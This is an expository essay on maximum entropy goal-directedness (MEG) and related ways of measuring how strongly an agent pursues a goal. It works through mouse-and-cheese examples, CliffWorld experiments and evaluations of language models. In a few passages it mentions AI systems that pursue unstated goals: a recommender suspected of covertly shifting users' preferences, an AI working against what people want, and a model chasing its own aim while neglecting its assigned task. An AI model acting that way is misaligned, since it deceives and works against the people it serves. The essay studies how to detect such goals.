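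For the 80% mouse this is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The mouse that always finds the cheese on the left and finds it 60% of the time on the right has the same expected utility, so it also scores 0.28. A mouse that always runs left gets the cheese half the time and scores zero, although we could predict its every move.

The figure of 0.28 bits also appeared earlier as Garrabrant's measure with its arguments exchanged, for a default success rate of 0.5 and an achieved rate of 0.8. The two measures agree because the difference in entropy equals the relative entropy of the best model with respect to the uniform policy, which is the smallest relative entropy of any policy that does as well. MEG is therefore Garrabrant's measure with its arguments exchanged, restricted to what the agent can do by choosing its actions and with random action as the default.

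In a deterministic environment, MEG can also equal ordinary bits of optimization. Suppose a mouse chooses between two rooms, A and B, and then between two doors. Cheese is behind one door in room A and both doors in room B, so three of the four routes lead to cheese. A mouse that always gets cheese has a MEG of 2 − log₂ 3 ≈ 0.42 bits. Random choices would succeed with probability 3/4, so the mouse's success also amounts to −log₂ (3/4) ≈ 0.42 bits of optimization.

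The two scores differ when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a gambler can choose whether to buy a ticket that wins one time in a thousand. Choosing at random would win once in 2,000 tries, so a gambler who buys the ticket and wins scores about 11 ordinary bits. MEG gives 1 bit to any gambler who always buys, win or lose, because the gambler controls only whether to buy.

### Formal properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties that they consider essential.

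Multiplying all utilities by a nonzero number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. If we double the utilities, for example, the policies that had an expected utility of 0.6 are exactly those that now have 1.2, so both utility functions produce the same family of models. Doubling the utilities halves the best β.

The score is never negative, because the uniform policy is one of the models. It is at most the sum of log₂ (number of actions) over all decisions, so a policy that makes ten choices among four actions can score up to 20 bits. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only one that attains the best possible expected utility. But if two of four actions are optimal, the best model splits its probability between them, and an agent that always takes one of the two scores 1 bit instead of 2. If all four are optimal, every policy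 scores zero.

**An agent that cannot affect the utility scores zero.** All its policies have the same expected utility, so the only model in the family is the uniform policy. The stone that prefers the laws of physics to hold therefore scores zero here too, and we don't need to forecast what would happen without the stone.

### Why a minimizer scores as high as a maximizer

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit for the goal of getting cheese, the same as one that always finds it. This follows from the first property, because multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score. The family contains models that do worse than random as well as models that do better. For example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 20% of the time has β = −log 2 and scores 0.28 bits.

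MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident. Doing reliably worse than chance takes as much steering as doing reliably better. If an AI system always did the opposite of what people want, a high score would be a useful warning. But a reader can't tell from the score whether the agent serves the goal or works against it. For anyone who needs to know, the paper suggests making the score negative whenever the agent's expected utility is below that of random action.

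In ordinary bits of optimization, the mouse that runs away scores zero, as the worst outcome always does.

### The contrast with inverse reinforcement learning

MEG adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with observed behaviour and tries to find the reward the agent is pursuing. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the agent in certain respects. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action may depend only on past states.

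Ziebart's method describes behaviour by a list of features, such as distance travelled and time spent near the cheese. It finds the one policy that matches the agent's average on every feature and is otherwise as random as possible. The feature weights in the policy's exponential formula are the inferred utilities, so the utility is always a weighted sum of the features. MEG works with any utility function, matches only the expected utility, and produces a family of models instead of one.

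Putting a known utility function straight into Ziebart's formula, without the family, amounts to fixing β at 1 and makes the result depend on the scale of the utilities. With utilities of +1 and −1, the formula predicts that a mouse goes towards the cheese 88% of the time. With +2 and −2, it predicts 98%. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, this doubling raises the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018 nats, so the mouse looks more goal-directed although its behaviour is the same. For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the doubling lowers the score from 0.24 to −0.18 bits, which means the cheese hypothesis now predicts its behaviour worse than a coin flip would.

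### When nobody knows the goal

Often we don't know what a system might be pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. For such cases they define MEG as the highest score under any utility function in a chosen class, such as all utility functions of certain target variables.

If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three kinds of utility function, since scale doesn't matter: those that favour cheese, those that favour its absence and those that are indifferent. With richer targets, the choice of target matters more. The mouse that always runs left scores zero if the target is the cheese and 1 bit if the target is its own position. Any agent that never varies its actions gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking those actions. The paper therefore advises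 against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes.

Leaving a variable out of the target can hide a goal. Suppose a robot brings tea or coffee as asked, and people ask for each equally often. If the target is only the drink, the robot looks like it picks drinks at random and scores zero, but if the target includes the request, it scores 1 bit. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal.

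The paper also proves that if an agent's actions can affect a distant variable only through a nearer one, the agent scores at least as high for the nearer variable as for the distant one. Suppose a student's work affects their chance of a job only through a grade, and a high grade gives a 90% chance of the job and a low grade 20%. A utility of 1 for getting the job and 0 for not getting it is then equivalent to a utility of 0.9 for a high grade and 0.2 for a low one. Every utility function over job outcomes has such an equivalent over grades, so the highest score for grades can't be lower. An observer who wants to know whether a system is working towards something far in the future can therefore look for evidence in its nearer effects.

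### Computing the score

With one decision, we can find the best β by hand. Agents usually make many decisions, so the models must account for later choices. The paper treats this case as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

The method for finding soft-optimal policies is soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At the last step, the soft value Q of an action is its expected utility. At each earlier step t, it is

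Q_t(action) = expected value of [U_t + (1/β) × log Σ e^(β Q_(t+1))]

where U_t is the utility received at that step and the sum runs over the actions available at the next. The policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ).

For very large β, the logarithm depends almost entirely on the value of the best next action, so the model plans as though it will make no mistakes. For a moderate β, the logarithm is also higher when there are several good options. Take the mouse with two rooms, a utility of 1 for cheese and β = 1. The soft value of room A, with one piece of cheese, is log(e + 1) = 1.31, and that of room B, with two, is log(2e) = 1.69. The model enters room B 59% of the time. A perfect mouse would have no reason to prefer room B, but a careless one is more likely to get cheese there because either choice leads to it.

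The algorithm finds the best β by following the slope of the model's score, which equals the agent's expected utility minus the model's. It raises β if the agent does better than the model and lowers it if the agent does worse. For the 80% mouse, starting at β = 0, the agent's expected utility is 0.6 and the model's is 0. With a step size of 1, β moves to 0.6, then 0.66, then 0.68, and settles at 0.69. The score has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at the wrong one. For a perfect agent, β grows without limit, but the score still converges.

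When the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β. This search can get stuck before reaching the maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

The calculation doesn't require an explicit causal model, but it does require running different policies in the environment. Recordings of the agent's behaviour are enough to score a given model, but not to construct one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large problems.

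### The CliffWorld experiments

The paper tests both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner, and the top row between them is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it meant to go. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. The unknown-utility version uses a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign a utility to each square.

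The first experiment uses ε-greedy policies, with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The scores are in nats, and those for the unknown utility are averages over several runs.

| ε | Score for the true reward | Score for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
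| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should, but those in the first column are surprisingly low. A perfect agent scores 37.8 nats on this task, and making one move in ten random cuts the score to 2.4. Because the score depends only on expected utility, a policy just 2.4 nats short of complete randomness could earn the same reward. This is probably because of the cliff, where one wrong step loses as much reward as a step in the goal square earns. A soft-optimal agent makes its mistakes where they lose little reward, whereas an ε-greedy agent makes them anywhere. The second column is far higher because the network can find a utility function that fits the agent's usual path much better than the true reward does.

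The score for the true reward rises slightly at the end, from 0.001 to 0.008. The calculation is deterministic, so the rise isn't noise between runs. The search for β may have stopped a little early, or an agent that mostly acts at random but sometimes heads for the goal may do slightly worse than a fully random one, which would give it a small score as a minimizer.

The second experiment keeps the agent optimal and makes the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to two, three and four along the top row and down the last column.

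| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The paper reports that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The figures support this for goal regions of up to three squares, but the score then rises from 16.8 to 18.9. The score for an unknown utility barely changes, because the optimal agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal region, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path best. Similarly, in the two-room example, a mouse that always takes the cheese in room A scores 0.42 bits for cheese in general and 2 bits for that particular piece.

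With one goal square, the true reward scores 37.8, which is higher than the best utility function that the network found. If the network can represent the true reward, its highest possible score is at least 37.8, so the average search fell short by about a tenth. A shortfall of this size on a grid of 40 squares suggests that scores for unknown goals in larger systems could be far too low.

### Criticism and later work

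Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize the measure using variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze has no cheese, so random walking looks the same as looking for cheese. MEG gives every policy zero, but they object that zero is also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. The objection would matter if MEG were a percentage of the maximum, but MEG is an amount of evidence, and zero correctly means that nothing the mouse does could tell us whether it wants cheese.

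In another variation a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how we describe the situation. But if the utility function depends only on falling in, all policies have the same expected utility and score zero under any description. Rajcic and Søgaard are right about goals that nobody has specified in advance, because if the target variables include the mouse's route, some utility function over routes will fit its behaviour.

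Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The mouse that always goes to room A scores higher for the narrower goal, but observing it in the current maze can't settle whether that is its real goal. Moving the cheese would help, since a mouse that wanted any cheese would change its route and one attached to room A would not. But MEG uses only the situations the agent actually meets.

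MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Two robots may have the same policy except in the first step, which takes one into a room where both would head straight for the charger and the other into a room where both would wander. Their scores can differ greatly. *Discovering agents*, a 2023 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that inspired MEG, avoids this by defining an agent as a system that would adapt if the effects of its actions changed. This definition only classifies systems as agents or non-agents, and the result depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in new environments from its past behaviour, assuming that an internal model of the world guides it. These bounds apply to any measure based on behaviour alone,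 however well it fits the old environment.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that choose at the same time, each anticipating what the other will do. A causal influence diagram can represent only one agent, and the versions for several agents quickly become too large to solve. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness is not an objective property. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), another mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, likewise accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. A follower of Dennett can agree with most of this, since Dennett treats attributing a goal to a system as a way of predicting what it will do.

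A different criticism comes from one of MEG's own inventors. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and similar measures equate goal-directedness with performance. For a known utility function this is literally true, since the score depends only on expected utility. They propose instead to ask how much of its ability an agent uses:

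GD = (agent's average reward − random policy's) / (best reward possible with the agent's abilities − random policy's)

Suppose two language models must build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and random choices give 15 cm on average. Both models average 16 cm, but the first measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm if it fully used that ability, while the second could not do better than 16 cm. The first has a GD of 1/2 and the second a GD of 1, but MEG would give them the same score.

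Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness (GD) as the share of the possible gain over random action that a model achieves, where the ceiling depends on the model's abilities. GD can be negative, so a model that does worse than random no longer looks like one that does better. To find the ceiling, they test each ability separately and simulate how well the model would do if it used them all. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. For example, the models measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. GD is only as accurate as the estimate of ability, and a value above 1 suggests that the estimate was too low.

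Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compare a language model with the optimal policy instead of random action. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. It chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser, so a low score could reflect a hard maze rather than a weak goal. They also put a useless key on one of two equally short routes, and the model picked it up in 67% of its attempts. If we treat this as a single choice between two routes, the MEG for picking up the key is about 0.09 bits, though nobody had given the model that goal. An evaluation that checked only whether the model reached its destination would have missed this.

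Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model, an approach that MacDermott and colleagues had suggested might eventually work better than watching behaviour. They could decode a rough map from its internal activity, showing the positions of the agent and the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard had failed at something similar. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. The two results are compatible, because the classifier had to recognize a goal from fixed weights, while Arghal and colleagues decoded the map from the activity of a network performing a task they had chosen. Neither experiment recovered an unknown goal from a network's internals.

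*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the predictive idea to groups and adds the interventions that MEG lacks. In its simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on how much their country may pollute. The researchers change the citizens' preferences and test whether they can predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. Their baseline is the forecast that pollution levels will not change.

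| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (voters pay for their effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Countries that use either of the first two rules behave much like single agents, unlike countries ruled by a random citizen. Zero on this scale corresponds to the forecast of no change, and a country that set its pollution at random would be far from zero.

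## What a uniformly random policy assumes, and the alternatives

MEG gives a score of zero to an agent that takes every available action equally often. This applies the principle of indifference to a list of actions, so the score depends on how the list divides behaviour into actions.

### A mouse with a hundred buttons

Suppose the mouse in the corridor moves by pressing buttons. With one button for left and one for right, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit. Suppose it instead has 100 buttons, 99 of which move it left. When the cheese is on the right, only one button works, and pressing it scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. When the cheese is on the left, 99 buttons work, and pressing one of them scores log₂ (100/99), or 0.01 bits. Each case comes up half the time, so the mouse's MEG is 3.33 bits, although it moves exactly as before.

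With 50 buttons for each direction, the score would stay at 1 bit, so the uneven split causes the problem. Dividing the score by its upper limit doesn't help, because the limit rises from 1 bit to 6.64 bits and the perfect mouse would fall from 100% to 50%.

With continuous actions, the score depends on how the actions are parametrized, as in the cube factory example. Suppose a robot can push a puck at any speed up to 2 metres per second, and the puck stays on the table at speeds up to 1. If a random policy picks speeds uniformly, it succeeds half the time, so a robot that always keeps the puck on the table scores 1 bit. If the robot's control sets the puck's energy instead, a uniformly random setting succeeds only a quarter of the time, because energy grows with the square of speed, and the same robot scores 2 bits.

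MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG may change when a target or decision variable has many fine-grained values instead of two, so they interpret the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a policy. On this reading, 3.33 bits is the correct amount of evidence against the hypothesis that the mouse presses buttons uniformly at random. But we wouldn't expect a mouse with no interest in cheese to run left 99 times in 100 just because of how the buttons are wired.

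Redundant actions are common. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) examined eight games from ProcGen, a suite of simple video games with procedurally generated levels. Each game offers 15 actions, but only 4 to 11 of them have distinct effects. In miner, three actions move left and three move right. Across the games, 32% to 66% of the entropy in the trained agents' choices came from choosing among actions with identical effects. In a game with four distinct actions, the upper limit on MEG is 3.9 bits per decision if we count all 15 actions and 2 bits if we count only the distinct ones.

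### Equal weights on steps or on destinations

A uniformly random policy also differs from equal weights on outcomes. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and takes 20 steps, each to the left or right. Its goal is to end as far right as possible, so it takes every step to the right. Random steps would do this with probability 2⁻²⁰, which makes the score 20 bits. But the agent can end in only 21 positions, one for each possible number of steps to the right. With equal weights on those positions, the score is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits.

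Random steps weight each position by the number of routes to it. One route leads to the far right, and 184,756 lead back to the start. An agent that aims to return to the start and succeeds therefore scores 2.5 bits against random steps and 4.4 bits against equal weights on positions.

The same effect occurs in systems that build molecules. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that adds one fragment at a time and has a score for each finished molecule. A maximum-entropy policy gives equal probability to all routes that end in equally good molecules, so a molecule that can be assembled in two orders comes up twice as often as an equally good one with a single order. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes the general case, in which the number of routes to an outcome multiplies its probability.

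Deleu and colleagues remove the bias by penalizing each route. They imagine taking the finished molecule apart, choosing at random which step to undo, and calculate the probability that this retraces the route. They then add the logarithm of that probability to the agent's reward. In the corridor, we can choose the penalty so that all 184,756 routes to the start together count as much as the single route to the far right.

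Under the resulting policy, an agent that has gone right on r of its first t steps goes right on the next step with probability (r + 1)/(t + 2). The probability of 20 steps to the right is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 20/21 = 1/21. This is Carnap's rule for the three switches, under which finding one switch on raises the probability for the next from 1/2 to 2/3. Equal weights on destinations therefore also describe a random policy in which the agent tends to keep going the way it has been going. The corridor doesn't determine whether an aimless agent would behave like this or toss a coin at every step.

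### Where MEG and bits of optimization agree

The agent that walks to the far right scores 20 bits on MEG, the same as its ordinary score against random steps. The two measures agree whenever an agent starts from a fixed position in a deterministic world, has the same number of actions at every step, and always gets the best result. They differ if any of these conditions fails.

Suppose an agent's utility is its final position, and it falls short of the best result by always taking 19 steps to the right and one to the left. Random steps do at least this well on 21 of the 2²⁰ routes, so the ordinary score is log₂(2²⁰/21) ≈ 15.6 bits. MEG uses the most random policy with the same average final position, which goes right with 95% probability at every step, and gives 14.3 bits. In a world without chance, MEG can't exceed the ordinary score of an agent that always gets the same result, because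 conditioning random action on doing at least that well also produces a policy with a high enough average.

The measures can differ when the agent faces more than one situation. A mouse pressing its 100 buttons at random gets the cheese 99% of the time when the cheese is on the left and 1% when it is on the right, so half the time overall if both sides are equally likely. Getting the cheese therefore scores 1 bit on the ordinary measure, however many buttons are for the left. MEG is 3.33 bits because it takes the logarithm in each situation before averaging.

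A trained agent may do worse than chance. In the ProcGen game heist, random play completes about 32% of new levels. Keshari found that trained agents complete about 29% when they sample from their policies, and only 5% when they always take their most probable action. One plausible explanation is that an agent that always takes its most probable action gets stuck repeating a failing route, while random play eventually reaches the goal by chance. MEG is positive for any policy whose expected utility differs from that of random action, so under MEG the stuck agent would count as steering away from the goal.

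### Merging equivalent actions

The obvious fix for the hundred buttons is to treat the 99 left buttons as one action, which brings the mouse back to 1 bit. The same idea appears in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards agents for both good results and varied actions. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) pointed out that varied actions don't produce varied results when several actions lead to the same next state, and proposed rewarding variety in the next states instead.

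Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Entropy*, applied a similar idea to repairing computer models of an organism's metabolism. Each repair is described by a list of reactions to add or delete, and many lists can describe the same repair. Ordinary entropy gives a repair with n equivalent lists an advantage proportional to log n. Gong and colleagues merge equivalent lists into classes and measure variety over the classes. They prove that a measure of variety is unaffected by how probability is divided within each class if and only if it depends only on each class's total probability.

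They tested this on 2,212 metabolic models that were not in the training data, with 32 attempts at each. Training without an entropy bonus produced a successful repair for 17.9% of the models, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary entropy bonus and 20.1% for the merged version. The merged version also rewards repairs for differing from one another, so merging alone may not explain the gain.

Merging actions requires knowing which are equivalent, and sometimes this can be determined mathematically. For example, when an agent builds a graph, attaching a new node to any of three interchangeable nodes gives the same graph. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) explains that training methods which count these as three actions give the step three times too much weight. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) proves that ignoring such equivalences can bias an agent towards less symmetric graphs, and corrects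 this by multiplying the reward by the number of symmetries of the finished graph.

It is harder to tell which actions are equivalent in a video game. Keshari counted two actions as equivalent if they led to the same images over the next five steps, a test that can miss later effects. When Keshari merged equivalent actions separately in each state, agents still looked undecided in two of the eight games, coinrun and heist. With a single list of equivalent actions for each game, agents still looked undecided in three: dodgeball, bossfight and heist.

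We could also merge all actions that satisfy the goal equally well. In the example with two rooms, three of four routes lead to cheese, and a mouse that always gets cheese scores 0.42 bits. If we merge those three routes, we have one class that leads to cheese and one that doesn't, so the mouse scores 1 bit. But this gives equal weights to outcomes, so it has all the problems of choosing a list of outcomes.

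### A stated reference policy

Instead of merging actions, we can give them unequal weights. Let π₀ be a reference policy that describes how an agent without the goal would act. For each level of expected utility, we choose the policy with the smallest relative entropy to π₀. At a single decision, the same derivation that gave the soft-optimal policy now gives

π(action) = π₀(action) × e^(β × Q(action)) / Z

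where Q is the action's expected utility and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score is the average of log₂ (π/π₀) over the agent's actions, at the best β. MEG is the special case in which π₀ is uniform, and π₀ plays the same part as Jaynes's measure m.

For the mouse, let π₀ press the right button half the time and each of the 99 left buttons with probability 1/198. Getting the cheese is then worth 1 bit whichever side it is on, and this doesn't change if we split a button into several, as long as we divide its probability among them. Similarly, as with m, the number of bits for a continuous action such as the speed of the puck doesn't depend on which variable describes it, as long as we convert the probabilities to match.

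Ordinary entropy lacks this property, as Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) show in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*. They argue that restating a robot's acceleration in feet per minute squared should not change its best policy. One of their examples amounts to a building with two doors, one leading straight out and the other to a hall with n exits. If all routes are equally good, a maximum-entropy policy gives each of the n + 1 routes the same probability, so it takes the direct door with probability 1/(n + 1).

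Their remedy is to divide the temperature, 1/β, by the logarithm of the number of actions in each state. The policy then takes the direct door one time in three, however many exits the hall has. With relative entropy to a policy that picks uniformly in each room, it takes that door one time in two. Adjusting the temperature doesn't fix the hundred-button example, though, because it only rescales β there. MEG already maximizes over β, so the score stays at 3.33 bits.

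A stated reference policy π₀ can be hard to specify. If we base it on records of what mice do when they aren't hungry, and none of those mice pressed the right button, then any mouse that does press it scores infinitely many bits. We also have to specify π₀ for every situation the agent reaches. A strong chess player reaches positions that an aimless player would almost never get into, so there are no records to copy.

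### Weighting policies by program length

A universal prior is meant to provide a single reference distribution over all policies. It gives a policy a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the policy. We can apply Yudkowsky's definition with policies as the outcomes and expected utility as the ranking. The target set then contains every policy that does at least as well as the agent's. The shortest program that computes a policy in that set contributes most of the set's probability, so the score is roughly the length of that program.

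Weighting policies by program length removes almost all of the dependence on the number of buttons, since "press a button that leads to the cheese" takes about the same number of bits with two buttons as with 100. In the corridor, "always go right" is a short program whether there are 20 steps or 20,000. But if a maze's only solution is a patternless sequence of 20 left and right turns, a program that solves it needs about 20 bits more than one with no route to store. With a uniformly random policy as the reference, the agents in the maze and the 20-step corridor both score 20 bits.

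Program length can also exclude contrived goals, such as doing exactly what the agent does. If we subtract the length of the goal's shortest description from the score, such a goal gets about zero, because describing it takes as many bits as describing the policy. A goal gets a high score only if it is much easier to describe than any policy that achieves it as well as the agent's does. To stop someone from attributing strange beliefs to the agent instead of a strange goal, we also have to subtract a penalty for the agent's assumptions about its environment. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalties for complex utility functions as an alternative to their own safeguard, which is to leave the agent's actions out of the target.

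The drawback is that no algorithm can compute K in general, and its value depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. This change hardly matters for a score of a million bits, but it can be larger than the mouse's whole score.

Program length also doesn't reflect running time. A program that tries all 2⁴⁰ possible plans and keeps the best may be only a few lines long, so an excellent plan would get a low score. We can add one bit to the length for every doubling of the running time. The search then adds about 40 bits, the same as writing a 40-bit plan into the program. But someone has to decide how many bits to add for each doubling of time or memory.

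### The best policy that sees nothing

Another baseline is the best result an agent could get without observing anything. A mouse that can't tell where the cheese is can still run left every time, and if the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time. Against this baseline, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, instead of the 1 bit it scores against a uniformly random policy. The number of buttons no longer matters, because the best policy without observations can always press the same one.

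*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, explains a theorem that uses this baseline. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published it in 2004. Let X be the state of the world before the agent acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The theorem treats optimization as a reduction in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). The mutual information I(X;A) is the number of bits by which learning the action reduces our uncertainty about X. A policy is blind if this is zero. The theorem is

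ΔH ≤ ΔH_MaxBlind + I(X;A)

where ΔH_MaxBlind is the largest reduction that any blind policy achieves from any initial distribution. Every bit of entropy reduction beyond that requires at least one bit of information about the world.

The proof is short. H(X) equals I(X;A) + H(X|A), where H(X|A) is the average entropy of X once we know the action. Knowing the action can't raise the average entropy of Y, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), and therefore

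ΔH ≤ I(X;A) + [H(X|A) − H(Y|A)]

Once we fix the action, the agent behaves like a blind policy that always takes that action. The bracket is therefore an average of the entropy reductions that blind policies achieve, each from its own initial distribution, so it can't exceed ΔH_MaxBlind.

The post illustrates blind and sighted policies with a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five bits, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000, and otherwise it is the computer's string. The best blind player reduces the entropy of the output only from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first two bits can reduce it to 4.64, and one who sees all five can reduce it to zero.

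In this game ΔH_MaxBlind is 1 bit, because the definition allows any initial distribution. If the computer chose only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player who always entered 11111 would always get 00000. The theorem therefore implies that a player who removes all 5 bits must have at least 4 bits of information about the computer's string. But a player can have all 5 bits of information and remove none, by seeing the whole string and entering its exact opposite.

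Scoring an agent against the best blind policy leaves out any knowledge that doesn't come from looking. If the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that always runs left has a MEG of 0.53 bits, but it scores zero against the best blind mouse. It may have learned where the cheese usually is, and many people would count running there as pursuing cheese. The agent that walks to the far end of the corridor also scores zero, since it never needs to look. Entropy reduction doesn't depend on preferences, so an agent that reliably produces the worst outcome reduces entropy as much as one that reliably produces the best.

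The choice between random and blind baselines changes conclusions about real agents. In ProcGen's dodgeball, the agents in Keshari's experiments averaged 1.09 points on new levels, more than twice the 0.47 of random play. But ProcGen's own scale sets zero at the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen. On that scale the agents score −0.02, so they do no better than the blind agent.

### Measured ability as the ceiling

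Everitt and colleagues measure how much of its ability an agent uses. They changed the top of the scale and kept random action at the bottom. To set the top for the task of building the tallest tower from two blocks, they had each language model estimate the height of single blocks from noisy measurements and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

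Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four types of task, which supports treating the result as a property of the model. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan them, so it received a lower score. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its results but left it well short of its full ability.

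A ceiling based on ability assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is as careless when it measures a single block as it is on the full task, the method underestimates its ability and the model looks fully goal-directed. The method also measures only the pursuit of the goal in the instructions. A model that prefers to finish quickly may pursue its own goal very competently while neglecting the tower.

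The floor also matters. Everitt and colleagues define it as a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, but their simulation of the tower task picks two blocks at random and stacks them. This gives finished towers equal weight, whereas an agent issuing random commands might keep measuring blocks or never complete a tower. With blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, the average random tower is 15 cm high.

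Suppose one model builds towers averaging 16 cm with a ceiling of 17 cm, and another averages 15.45 cm with a ceiling of 16 cm. If the floor is 15 cm, the average height from random commands, the first model covers 0.50 of the distance from floor to ceiling and the second covers 0.45. If random commands averaged 14 cm instead, the second would lead by 0.73 to 0.67. Arghal and colleagues compare agents with the optimal policy, which requires no floor.
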